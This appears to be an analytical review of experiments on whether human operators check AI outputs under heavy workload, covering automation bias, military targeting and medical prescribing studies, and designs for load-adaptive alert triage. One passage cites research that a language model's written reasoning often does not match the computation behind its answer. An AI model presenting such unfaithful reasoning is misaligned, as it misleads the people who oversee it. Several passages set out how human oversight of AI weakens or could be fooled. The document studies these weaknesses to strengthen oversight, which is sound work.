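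The CAE and Dstl assistant's window stayed on the monitor in the unaided scenarios but did not update, so the higher workload with the assistant came from new text arriving in the window, not from screen layout alone. The comparison may still be a little unfair if the inactive window took up room that a normal display would have used for the map.

None of these experiments tested the kind of help that supporters of military AI expect to save the most effort, such as summarizing dozens of intelligence reports. Participants had a manageable amount of information and mostly had to watch a situation and react. An aid that removes hours of reading could reduce workload even if checking its output took considerable effort. The results therefore apply less to intelligence summaries than to advice that arrives while an operator is busy with a live situation.

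### Why none of these experiments isolates checking

None of the experiments in the table held the AI output constant while changing how much people verified it. Price and colleagues let people choose whether to check. Stevenson required confirmation in every drive, so comparing the drives cannot show the effect of checking.

An online experiment by Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, reported in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, comes closer in one respect. It used the dispatch of delivery trucks as a stand-in for military path planning, in which analysts weigh distance, available vehicles and target priority. The team recruited 247 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to check the quality of software recommendations that were between 40% and 100% accurate, and could revise them.

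In this study, participants' only task was to review an AI output, like a staff officer reviewing an AI-drafted plan. But the hypotheses concerned trust and performance, not workload. Every participant had to check the output, so there was no comparison group to show the workload without checking. Varying the AI's accuracy also changes how much repair work people must do, as well as how many errors they find.

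In one condition of *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), five AI agents write a complete plan for a simulated emergency similar to a chemical spill, and a human incident commander accepts or rejects it. The paper says this puts "the entire cognitive validation load on a single human". In the comparison condition, three people manage the incident by hand with spreadsheets, maps and a chat room. Any difference in workload between the two conditions could therefore come from the number of people, the tools or the loss of control over the plan's details, as well as from checking.

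Scielzo and Lin's flight simulator study had the most promising design for this question. Each participant flew a simulated F-16 with four uncrewed aircraft, which combined their sensor data into a score for how likely each suspected air-defence site was to be real. The score was sometimes misleading, and participants could either accept it or check it against the readings from individual aircraft. They rated their workload after each of four missions.

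In one mission that began with three bad scores and included hostile boats to avoid, people who reported higher workload tended to identify fewer sites correctly (a correlation of −0.45). The workload may have caused mistakes, or people who were struggling may have found the mission harder. Scielzo and Lin recorded how participants used the tablet but did not report whether those who opened the sensor readings more often had a higher workload.

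## Whether operators under load still check

An AI system can pass a workload test because its users have stopped checking its outputs. An analyst who receives 40 summaries an hour can't spend 2 minutes checking each one, but could skim each for 20 seconds and click "accept". Skimming all 40 takes about 13 minutes, so the analyst keeps up with the queue and reports a light workload, while every error they miss reaches the commander.

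Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, calls this habit "accept-and-forget thinking" in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He expects stress, fatigue and information overload to push leaders towards it, because a quick and confident answer is the easiest to accept. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the same institute, argues that human overrides late in an engagement are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue explain reports of target reviews lasting under a minute.

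Hay's experimental evidence comes from NASA flight-deck studies in which some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less with each other before deciding. The studies compare crews with and without an automated aid, so they don't show what happens as crews get busier. Hay accepts that nobody yet knows how much automation bias will affect Army units under the stress of combat.

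### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check isn't always careless. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose one summary in ten contains an error, a 2-minute check catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through adds an hour of work later. A check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes on average. If a better model cuts errors to one summary in a hundred, the same check saves only 29 seconds and is no longer worth the 2 minutes it takes.

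Checking a summary causes more delay when the analyst is under heavy load. A 2-minute check takes only the analyst's 2 minutes when the queue is empty, but when five other summaries are waiting, it also delays each of them by 2 minutes. If a minute's delay to a summary matters as much as a minute of the analyst's time, the check is then equivalent to 12 minutes of the analyst's time. Hurrying probably also lowers d, since a rushed reader misses more.

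| Situation | Chance of error | Loss avoided (minutes) | Average saving (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors, empty queue | 10% | 60 | 4.8 | 2 | Yes |
| Rare errors, empty queue | 1% | 60 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| Frequent errors, five waiting | 10% | 60 | 4.8 | 12 | No |
| Rare but serious errors, five waiting, for the organisation | 1% | 6,000 | 48 | 12 | Yes |
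| The same errors, for an operator who bears 2% of the loss | 1% | 120 | 1 | 2 | No |

The last two rows show the dangerous case, in which the operator does the checking but other people suffer most of the harm if an error gets through. In the example, even when the operator counts only their own 2 minutes and ignores the delay to the queue, the check isn't worth making to them. Operators don't calculate this explicitly, but they still have an incentive to skip the check.

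Relying on AI may further reduce the operator's share of the loss. Hay points out that a commander who trusts their own intuition and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say they used the most advanced tool available. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a related worry, moral buffering, in which people let a machine decide partly to protect themselves from guilt. By contrast, the Danish software engineers who reviewed AI output line by line knew they would have to answer for it.

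Rare errors also make it hard to learn how often the system is wrong. If 1% of summaries contain an error and a check catches 80% of them, about 45% of analysts would find no errors in their first 100 checks. After more than three hours of checking, these analysts could easily conclude that the system doesn't make mistakes.

The rule is incomplete, because people who check sometimes reject a correct output. Including that possibility gives

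p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

where f is the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct output and M is the resulting loss. Suppose f is 2%. Among 10,000 summaries with 100 errors, the check removes 80 faulty summaries and 198 sound ones. Even if checking took no time, it would do more harm than good unless missing an error was about two and a half times as bad as losing a sound summary.

An operator who leaves a very reliable system alone may be making a sensible choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Reliance becomes automation bias when it exceeds what the system's accuracy and the stakes justify.

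### How automation bias and algorithm aversion arise

Automation bias produces errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine failed to flag). Checking outputs does little to prevent omissions, such as the missing withdrawal order in the Karsa example.

A common explanation is that people are "cognitive misers" who save mental effort when they can. They use a machine's answer as a shortcut and stop looking for information themselves. But people may also look at the right evidence without taking it in. An analyst can open last week's damage report, see the word "bridge", and close the report without noticing that it describes a cracked span.

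Algorithm aversion may arise because people lose confidence in software after seeing it make a mistake. They may also trust their own eyes more than a system whose workings they can't see, especially if a wrong decision could kill someone.

Both tendencies save the effort of checking. An analyst who rejects the whole Karsa summary because "it always gets tanks wrong" has checked no more than one who forwards it unread. Someone might later have to write the summary by hand, but the analyst can reject it without looking at any evidence. Overloaded staff could therefore fall into either habit.

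The percentage of outputs that people accept doesn't show whether they checked them. People who check well accept correct outputs much more often than wrong ones, so a study needs to report the acceptance rate for each and, ideally, which evidence people looked at.

### Divided attention and difficult checks

Researchers who study how people work with machines have traditionally blamed complacency on divided attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

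*Monitoring automated system single failure vigilance and task complexity effects* reports an experiment in which automation failed once during simulated flight. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing the failure than people watching for engine malfunctions under manual control. More people noticed the failure in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. The same decline occurred in a simple watching task, so monitoring can weaken even when people have no other task.

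Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, question whether divided attention is necessary for automation bias. They searched research from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, 40 of which met their criteria. Participants had to be able to verify the automation and do the task by hand, so that errors couldn't be due to having no alternative to the automation. They also rated the verification complexity of each task.

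They found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complex to verify. They conclude that automation bias appears to depend on a decision's cognitive load, whether or not the person is doing something else.

Verification complexity makes checking harder and less useful. Checking the claim about the 3rd Tank Battalion takes more effort than checking a "tank" label and is more likely to miss the error, so an operator might skip the check even with only one summary to review.

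The review can't establish that complexity causes automation bias, because it compares experiments that used different people and machines. Few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common with automation than without it. Only six concerned health care, and all of them predate today's language models.

### An experiment that recorded the checking

The most useful experiment for this question comes from medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues reported its main results in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). Analyses of the participants' mental load and checking followed in 2018 and 2019.

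In their 2019 analysis *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study. The students prescribed medicines for simulated patients, and in each scenario one medicine was dangerous for the patient. In some scenarios, software correctly warned them about it. In others, the software missed the danger and gave a false alarm about a safe medicine, or was switched off.

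The students could check any medicine in a drug reference built into the prescribing system, and the researchers logged which pages the students opened and for how long. The researchers told them that the alerts could be wrong and that the reference should take priority. The simpler scenarios had three medicines and three relevant facts about the patient, while the complex ones had eight medicines and nine facts. Students found the complex ones significantly more mentally demanding.

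| Scenario | Share of task time spent reading the drug reference |
|---|---|
| No software | 34.0% |
| Software that gave wrong alerts | 26.6% |
| Software that gave correct alerts | 18.2% |
| Simpler scenarios | 33.6% |
| Complex scenarios | 19.5% |

These percentages cover only the roughly two-thirds of scenarios in which students opened the reference. Eleven students never opened it.

Students read less with software than without it. Part of that was harmless, because correct alerts showed them where to look, and they were about as likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine as they were without software. But when the software did not flag the dangerous medicine, significantly fewer students opened that page, and those who didn't open it missed the danger more often.

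Students typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds on a simpler scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a complex one. Multiplying these times by the percentages in the table gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for the simpler scenario's three medicines and 63 seconds for the complex one's eight, so reading time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8 under the heavier load. Students seem to have had about a minute for checking, regardless of how many medicines there were.

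That fits the view that people under load check less, but the errors don't fit it as well. Students were about as likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine in complex scenarios as in simpler ones, and neither complexity nor interruptions increased automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simpler scenarios may have been demanding enough to trigger the bias.

When the software was wrong, 46% of students missed the danger despite opening the page that would have revealed it, compared with 35% without software. A headquarters that counts opened documents as completed checks would therefore miss many failures.

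The 2018 analysis bears most directly on workload scores. Students who missed a dangerous medicine had a lower cognitive load than those who caught it, partly because they put less mental effort into the work. There was no such difference for students who acted on false alarms.

The experiment compared students' work with and without an aid and, unlike most studies, also measured how much they checked. Students were not randomly assigned to check more or less, so careful students may both read more and make fewer mistakes. The students had no deadline or competing duties, and they were less experienced than practising doctors. Analysts handling 40 summaries an hour might behave differently.

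Later medical experiments have found strong effects of wrong advice, though the best-known ones varied things other than load. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The supposed AI gave correct advice on the first 10, then wrong advice on 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the advice was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. All of them could have checked the advice against the image in front of them.

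*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Military experiments have given more reassuring results. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

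Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did five easier trials and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right.

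In the harder trials, the picture sometimes hid one of the three features, so participants couldn't always verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore used only the easier trials to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
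| Adjusted estimate of how often people followed wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw percentages, mainly because they have a different denominator. The 236 cadets did five easier trials each and received AI advice in 44% of all trials, which implies about 519 easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44). The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. The table's totals are very close to these figures, so they appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

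A rate of following wrong advice makes sense only for trials in which the advice was wrong. If that was about half the trials, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of roughly 258, or 7.8%, and the public in 143 of roughly 796, or 18.0%. The adjusted estimates come from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI, but counting only trials with wrong advice explains nearly all of the increase.

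The figures for algorithm aversion are more doubtful. If about half the advice was correct, 229 refusals out of 258 would mean that cadets rejected 89% of correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who kept it because the AI agreed.

In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier trials, about 199 of the 229 "rejections" were cases in which they agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 45% figure therefore can't show how often people rejected good advice, or that cadets and the public were equally averse to it.

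The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though military training may not be the cause. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets also differed from the public in many other ways and took the test three years later.

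Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. They seem to have adjusted their trust to what they knew about the adviser, while the public made almost no distinction between the two descriptions.

The experiment is limited as a test of checking under load, though, because participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. They had already done most of the work of checking, whereas a busy analyst often sees the AI's answer first and then has to decide whether to look at the evidence. Kahn and colleagues used time limits to increase cognitive load, but did not measure workload or report whether people followed wrong advice more often at 7 seconds than at 10. They also couldn't test errors of omission.

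### Israeli personnel and approvals of strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, 2026) reports two experiments with Israeli military personnel and finds algorithm aversion. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 participants used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system.

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experimental survey in which people judge intelligence from either AI or human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

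This experiment is good evidence against the idea that military staff automatically defer to a machine, because it used a realistic interface and far more people than most military experiments. But approval rates alone don't show whether the participants judged the targets well. Approving fewer of the AI's targets was a mistake if its information was as good as the human analysts', and sensible if its information was less reliable.

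The results also don't show how much anyone checked. Some participants may have studied the AI's evidence and found it unconvincing, while others may have refused to approve a strike as soon as they saw that a machine had suggested it. Neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract includes a measure of workload or a comparison between busy and unhurried participants. Shereshevsky calls it "a single study with clear limitations" and wants more research on when people rely on AI.

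### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

Dobos and colleagues found no detectable effect of AI labels on shooting decisions. In August and September 2024, they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, and was supposed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those a vision model produces, and these could be right or wrong.

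Trainees made about as many correct decisions whether the labels were correct, wrong or absent. The object the person in the clip held often mattered much more. In one set of clips, a person carried either a rifle or a camera, and trainees did far worse with the camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees viewing the higher-resolution clips made the right decision about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera. Correct labels apparently didn't help, even though trainees had plenty of room to improve.

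Some trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. The trainees could also see the scene for themselves. Radiologists could see their mammograms too, yet they often followed wrong advice. Perhaps they deferred because classifying a mammogram is a finer judgment than spotting a weapon, or because they had come to trust the advice after ten correct suggestions in a row.

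The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In another set of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was positive, but the margin of error included no effect and a slightly harmful one.

If the trainees did ignore the labels, they were doing the whole task themselves and weren't checking AI output in any useful sense. Working this way protects against wrong labels but loses any benefit from correct ones. An analyst who did the same with a summary of forty reports would have to read all forty.

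### Whether the military results refute the idea

The experiments differ in what they measured and in whether participants could make a real check:

| Study | Was load varied? | Was workload measured? | Could people check? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 120 medical students | Yes, by complexity | Yes | Yes, in a drug reference | Less checking with software and in complex scenarios |
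| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | Not in the results reviewed | Not in the results reviewed | Yes, in the image | Many followed wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Yes, but no separate results for automation bias | No | Yes, in the easier trials, before the advice | Cadets followed less wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare*, 2,015 Israeli personnel | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Fewer approvals when a machine supplied the information |
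| Dobos and colleagues, 81 trainee officers | No separate test | Not reported | Yes, by watching the scene | No detectable effect of labels |

The Israeli personnel were more reluctant to trust the machine than to trust a human analyst, and the cadets usually stuck with their own answers. These results refute a crude version of the argument, in which military personnel approve whatever the computer suggests. Even so, an 8.3% chance of following each piece of wrong advice would be high if it carried over to target nominations.

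None of the three military studies tested whether people check less as they get busier. In the prescribing experiment, which comes closest, students with more medicines spent less time checking each one but did not make more errors attributable to automation bias.

Evidence from patent examination also suggests that load reduces checking. Examiners who had less time for each application searched less and granted more weak patents. Time spent reading reports also fell in the CAE and Dstl simulation, but this is weaker evidence because it fell even at low demand, so overload may not have been the cause.

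The claim that a low workload score can hide missing checks has better support, because the students who overlooked dangerous medicines were under less load than those who caught them. Headquarters staff who distrust an AI system and ignore it would also report no extra work from checking it. They would follow none of its wrong advice, but they would still have to find the targets and read the reports themselves.

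## Whether checking can be made easier

In the drone studies, performance fell above 70% utilisation. For an analyst who receives 40 summaries an hour to stay at that level, each check would have to take 63 seconds instead of 2 minutes, or the flow would have to drop to 21 summaries an hour. Designers of decision-support systems mostly try to shorten the check. Sceptics reply that analysts will then be sent more outputs to fill the time saved, so the only remedy is to send fewer outputs or send them more slowly.

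*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, tries to make checking easier through system design. A coordinating program divides a commander's request among specialised AI agents, which is attractive because software then does the searching. Each recommendation must come with reasons that the user can trace to the data behind it, and a human must approve anything that could affect operational or weapon systems.

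The sceptics' main reason is that faster systems don't leave people with more time. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, argue that as automated systems propose options faster, aircrews have to decide more often and more quickly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists sufficient time among the things operators need to assess AI-generated plans critically instead of passively accepting them. Some parts of a check are also hard to shorten, since a linguist can't listen to a four-minute recording in one minute. If quicker checks led a headquarters to double its flow to 80 summaries an hour, each check would have to take less than 32 seconds.

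### Showing the system's reasons

Transparency means showing the operator a system's reasons, data sources or uncertainty. The clearest evidence that it can help people catch errors comes from the US Army Research Laboratory's experiments with RoboLeader, a program that recommends routes. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 students and local residents in Florida guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for hostile people. Over three missions, RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from headquarters contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones.

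Twenty people saw only the recommendation, 20 also saw the reason for it, and 20 saw the reason and the age of the information behind it.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | Correct proposals rejected, out of 12 | Average decision time | Usability rating (8 to 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 seconds | 46.8 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 seconds | 40.8 |
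| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 seconds | 45.8 |

Giving a short reason with each proposal cut the acceptance of wrong proposals from 54% to 19%, but adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to ambiguity. A report of enemy activity is easy to use, but someone who learns that the report is six hours old also has to judge whether it is still accurate.

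Neither NASA-TLX scores nor eye measures showed a significant difference in workload between the groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation paused while participants decided. They never had to read the reason while watching for threats, as they would in a working headquarters. Participants gave the lowest usability rating to the version with which they accepted the fewest wrong proposals, so a unit that chose its software by user satisfaction would have picked a worse version.

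In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often they accepted bad advice. Perhaps a reason helps mainly when it gives operators information they don't already have.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, recommends hiding most of this information. The study tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, each did four jobs at once: tracking a moving circle, answering radio calls, managing fuel and responding to warning lights. Software could take over any of these jobs and do it about as well as a novice.

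The transparent display had a panel showing the software's estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which the software would step in. The opaque display showed only the switches for each job. Handovers were either voluntary, where the software suggested taking over or returning a job and the pilot decided, or forced, where the software acted by itself. Every pilot did ten minutes of each combination of display and handover method.

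Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload (p = .002) and advise opaque displays by default, with explanations available on request. Their own averages give that advice little support. The table reverses the minus signs that they added to some scores, so that a higher number is better in every row except workload:

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
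|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Response to warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Felt workload hardly changed (p = .765 for transparency). The .002 comes from a test that combined ten measures, including performance scores. Such a test can show that two displays produced different results, but not which was harder to use. Most of the difference came from multitasking and the warning lights. Vogl and colleagues write that transparency made pilots worse at both, but their table shows them doing better. The text and table also conflict on which display helped pilots predict what would happen next. Unless the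 table is mislabelled, the panel may have helped more than it hurt.

The results for voluntary handover are more consistent. Pilots who approved each change understood the situation better and handled radio calls better, with no significant rise in felt workload. This is mildly encouraging for approval steps in general. But the study measured the load of reading a display and making small decisions, not the load of checking, because the panel described what the automation was doing and nobody had to compare a claim with independent evidence.

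### When an explanation becomes more to read

Suppose an analyst receives 40 summaries an hour, each with a 100-word explanation, and reads 200 words a minute. Reading every explanation takes 20 minutes of each hour. That is worthwhile only if an explanation saves more than half a minute of searching or helps the analyst catch errors they would otherwise miss. Reading only a quarter of the explanations takes five minutes, but the analyst then has to guess which summaries need one.

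Checking takes much less reading when the AI points the user to the relevant evidence. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant that highlights the tracks of objects moving into a camp's security perimeter. The user can look at the highlighted track and judge whether the alert is plausible. A link to the relevant seconds of an intercept would work similarly.

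A written explanation can also contain false claims. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research finding that the reasoning a language model writes out often doesn't match the computation that produced its answer, so an analyst who finds that reasoning persuasive has learned little about whether the answer is right. Reading an explanation doesn't check the answer, though it can lead the analyst to independent evidence.

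Explanations can also make people more willing to accept an output. According to the abstract that Schneier reprints, they made Israeli personnel less reluctant to rely on AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which explanations did not stop people from following wrong advice, and sometimes made the problem worse, because people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

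### Making people think before they accept

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different remedy, the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users think about an output before they can continue. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, for example by requiring a doctor to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. The reconnaissance assistant uses a much weaker version, a compulsory click on each report to confirm that the user has seen it. The click leaves a useful record but requires no thought.

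In the online experiment, 214 people reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as a news summary and tidied meeting minutes. For each piece, they saw the AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. After a first look, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

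All four groups saw the same outputs with the same errors, and only the compulsory reflection varied. Few experiments come closer to isolating the effort of checking. Perceived workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39).

Reflection may still take effort, because people in the control group were already reviewing the output. They also had to read the plan and draft and report any problems, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The experiment measured only what a prompt adds to a review, so it could not measure the effect of reviewing on someone who would otherwise have used the draft unread.

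The benefit is uncertain too. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if question (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but no prompted group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but their direct comparisons support this only relative to the what-if prompt.

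Their adjusted analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, seems to point the other way. In it, the assumptions group has less than half the control group's odds of an accurate review. But it also ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw results show them doing worse. Both reversals would follow if the analysis had counted accurate reviews as inaccurate. In that case it would favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues would have to check the coding to settle this.

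Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a good prompt might work. While answering, they often went back to the source material, even if they had barely looked at it before, which let them check the output rather than just judge whether it seemed plausible. Some found the what-if question hard work, and one said it "interrupted my thought process".

An interruption matters more on a watch floor than in a writing task. Participants also saw the prompt only five times. An operator who saw it 40 times an hour might learn to choose any answer that opened the next screen, and the prompt would then work no better than the compulsory click and take longer. Reserving it for target nominations and other outputs with serious consequences would limit both problems.

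### Training people to validate targets

Hurault and colleagues tested whether practice makes checking better or easier. Forty military aircrew, with an average age of 24, flew a fighter at low altitude in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a cockpit display showed a target and a reference object, with a sentence describing the position of one relative to the other. The display imitated a proposal from an autonomous drone accompanying the fighter. The sentence was false half the time, and participants had ten seconds to judge whether it matched the picture.

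After this flight, 18 of them spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer making 160 similar judgments, with feedback on each. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Average | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Untrained group, before | Untrained group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Response time | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
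| Workload (shortened NASA-TLX) | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

At first the aircrew did no better than if they had guessed, which would have made 50% of their judgments wrong. A headquarters that had counted their responses as human validation would have been badly misled. Training roughly halved the errors, a large gain for 45 minutes' work. But at one proposal every 90 seconds, a trained crew member would still misjudge about ten an hour.

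Felt workload fell by similar amounts in both groups, probably because the second flight was more familiar. The trained group saved 1.5 seconds per judgment and the untrained group 0.8 seconds. At 40 proposals an hour, training saved only about an extra half a minute each hour, so it improved the quality of the checks much more than the number a person could do.

Every participant had to validate the proposals, so the experiment can't show how much load validation added to flying. The results cover errors, response times and workload, but not how well participants flew, and some participants may have neglected the aircraft to study the picture.

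The training was also narrow. Participants practiced only the judgment they were tested on, which would not help an analyst notice that a translation had added a battalion's name that wasn't in the original. Because different AI products fail in different ways, a unit would probably need separate practice for each, repeated whenever a new model made new kinds of mistakes. This would still cost much less than hiring more analysts. Nobody has yet measured whether the benefit lasts beyond a day.

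### Fitting the check to the risk and the operator's load

Better checks don't help with items that nobody has time to open. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which network security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said 83% of them were false. At 2 minutes each, checking them all would keep more than six people busy around the clock.

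The usual way to reduce checking is to send people only the alerts that the software rates as risky or uncertain. Conklin and colleagues object that this approach doesn't account for changes in how much the reviewer can handle. Their example is a submarine fire control technician, who tracks other vessels and plans weapon use. In their concept, the technician also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An alert about a hidden intruder may appear in the same list as one about outdated printer software.

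They propose estimating the technician's load from data that the submarine already records, without electrodes or eye trackers:

| Data from the submarine | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| Torpedo in the water, weapon powered or man overboard | High |
| Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface | High |
| More than 15 other vessels tracked | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
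| Five to 15 other vessels tracked | Medium |
| Submarine deep | Low |
| Training displays in use | Low |

The software would combine this estimate with the risk of each alert and choose one of four responses:

- handle the alert automatically and record it
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask the technician to examine all of the reasoning
- send the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate

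Suppose 30 alerts arrive in an hour, a full examination takes 4 minutes and a spot check takes 1. On a quiet watch with 39 minutes to spare, the technician can fully examine three alerts and spot-check the other 27. During a tense passage with 10 minutes to spare, the technician has time for two full examinations and two spot checks, and the software handles the other 26 alerts alone. If 1% of those conceal a real intrusion that the software has misjudged, the crew misses about one every four busy hours.

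Nobody has tested the proposal. Its central claim is that a vessel's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. They also say that the load rules need calibrating against real data. A busy crew might review alerts well, or a bored crew on a quiet, deep transit might review them badly.

The greatest danger is that the system would hide errors when the crew is busiest. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that a submarine in shallow, crowded water is hard to operate and especially vulnerable to an intrusion. They therefore keep a separate estimate of cyber exposure, which rises when the submarine has active outside connections. When exposure is high, the software shows more alerts regardless of the crew's load. It suppresses only low-value alerts when the load is high.

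This helps, but it leaves gaps. Malicious software that entered the network last week may do its damage after the submarine has cut its connections, when the exposure estimate is low. The alert software also classifies which alerts have low value, so if it misclassifies an intrusion as a printer fault, the crew won't see the alert. An enemy might also be able to influence the load estimate, for example by sending enough boats into the area to take the count above 15.

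Conklin and colleagues add two safeguards. The software keeps a record of every alert it hides, and it regularly makes the technician review a sample of them. Sampling is better at measuring the error rate than at stopping a particular error. If the technician reviews one in 20 hidden alerts and 1% of them are misjudged, the sample will contain an average of one mistake per 2,000 hidden alerts. At 26 hidden alerts an hour, that is one mistake about every 77 busy hours.

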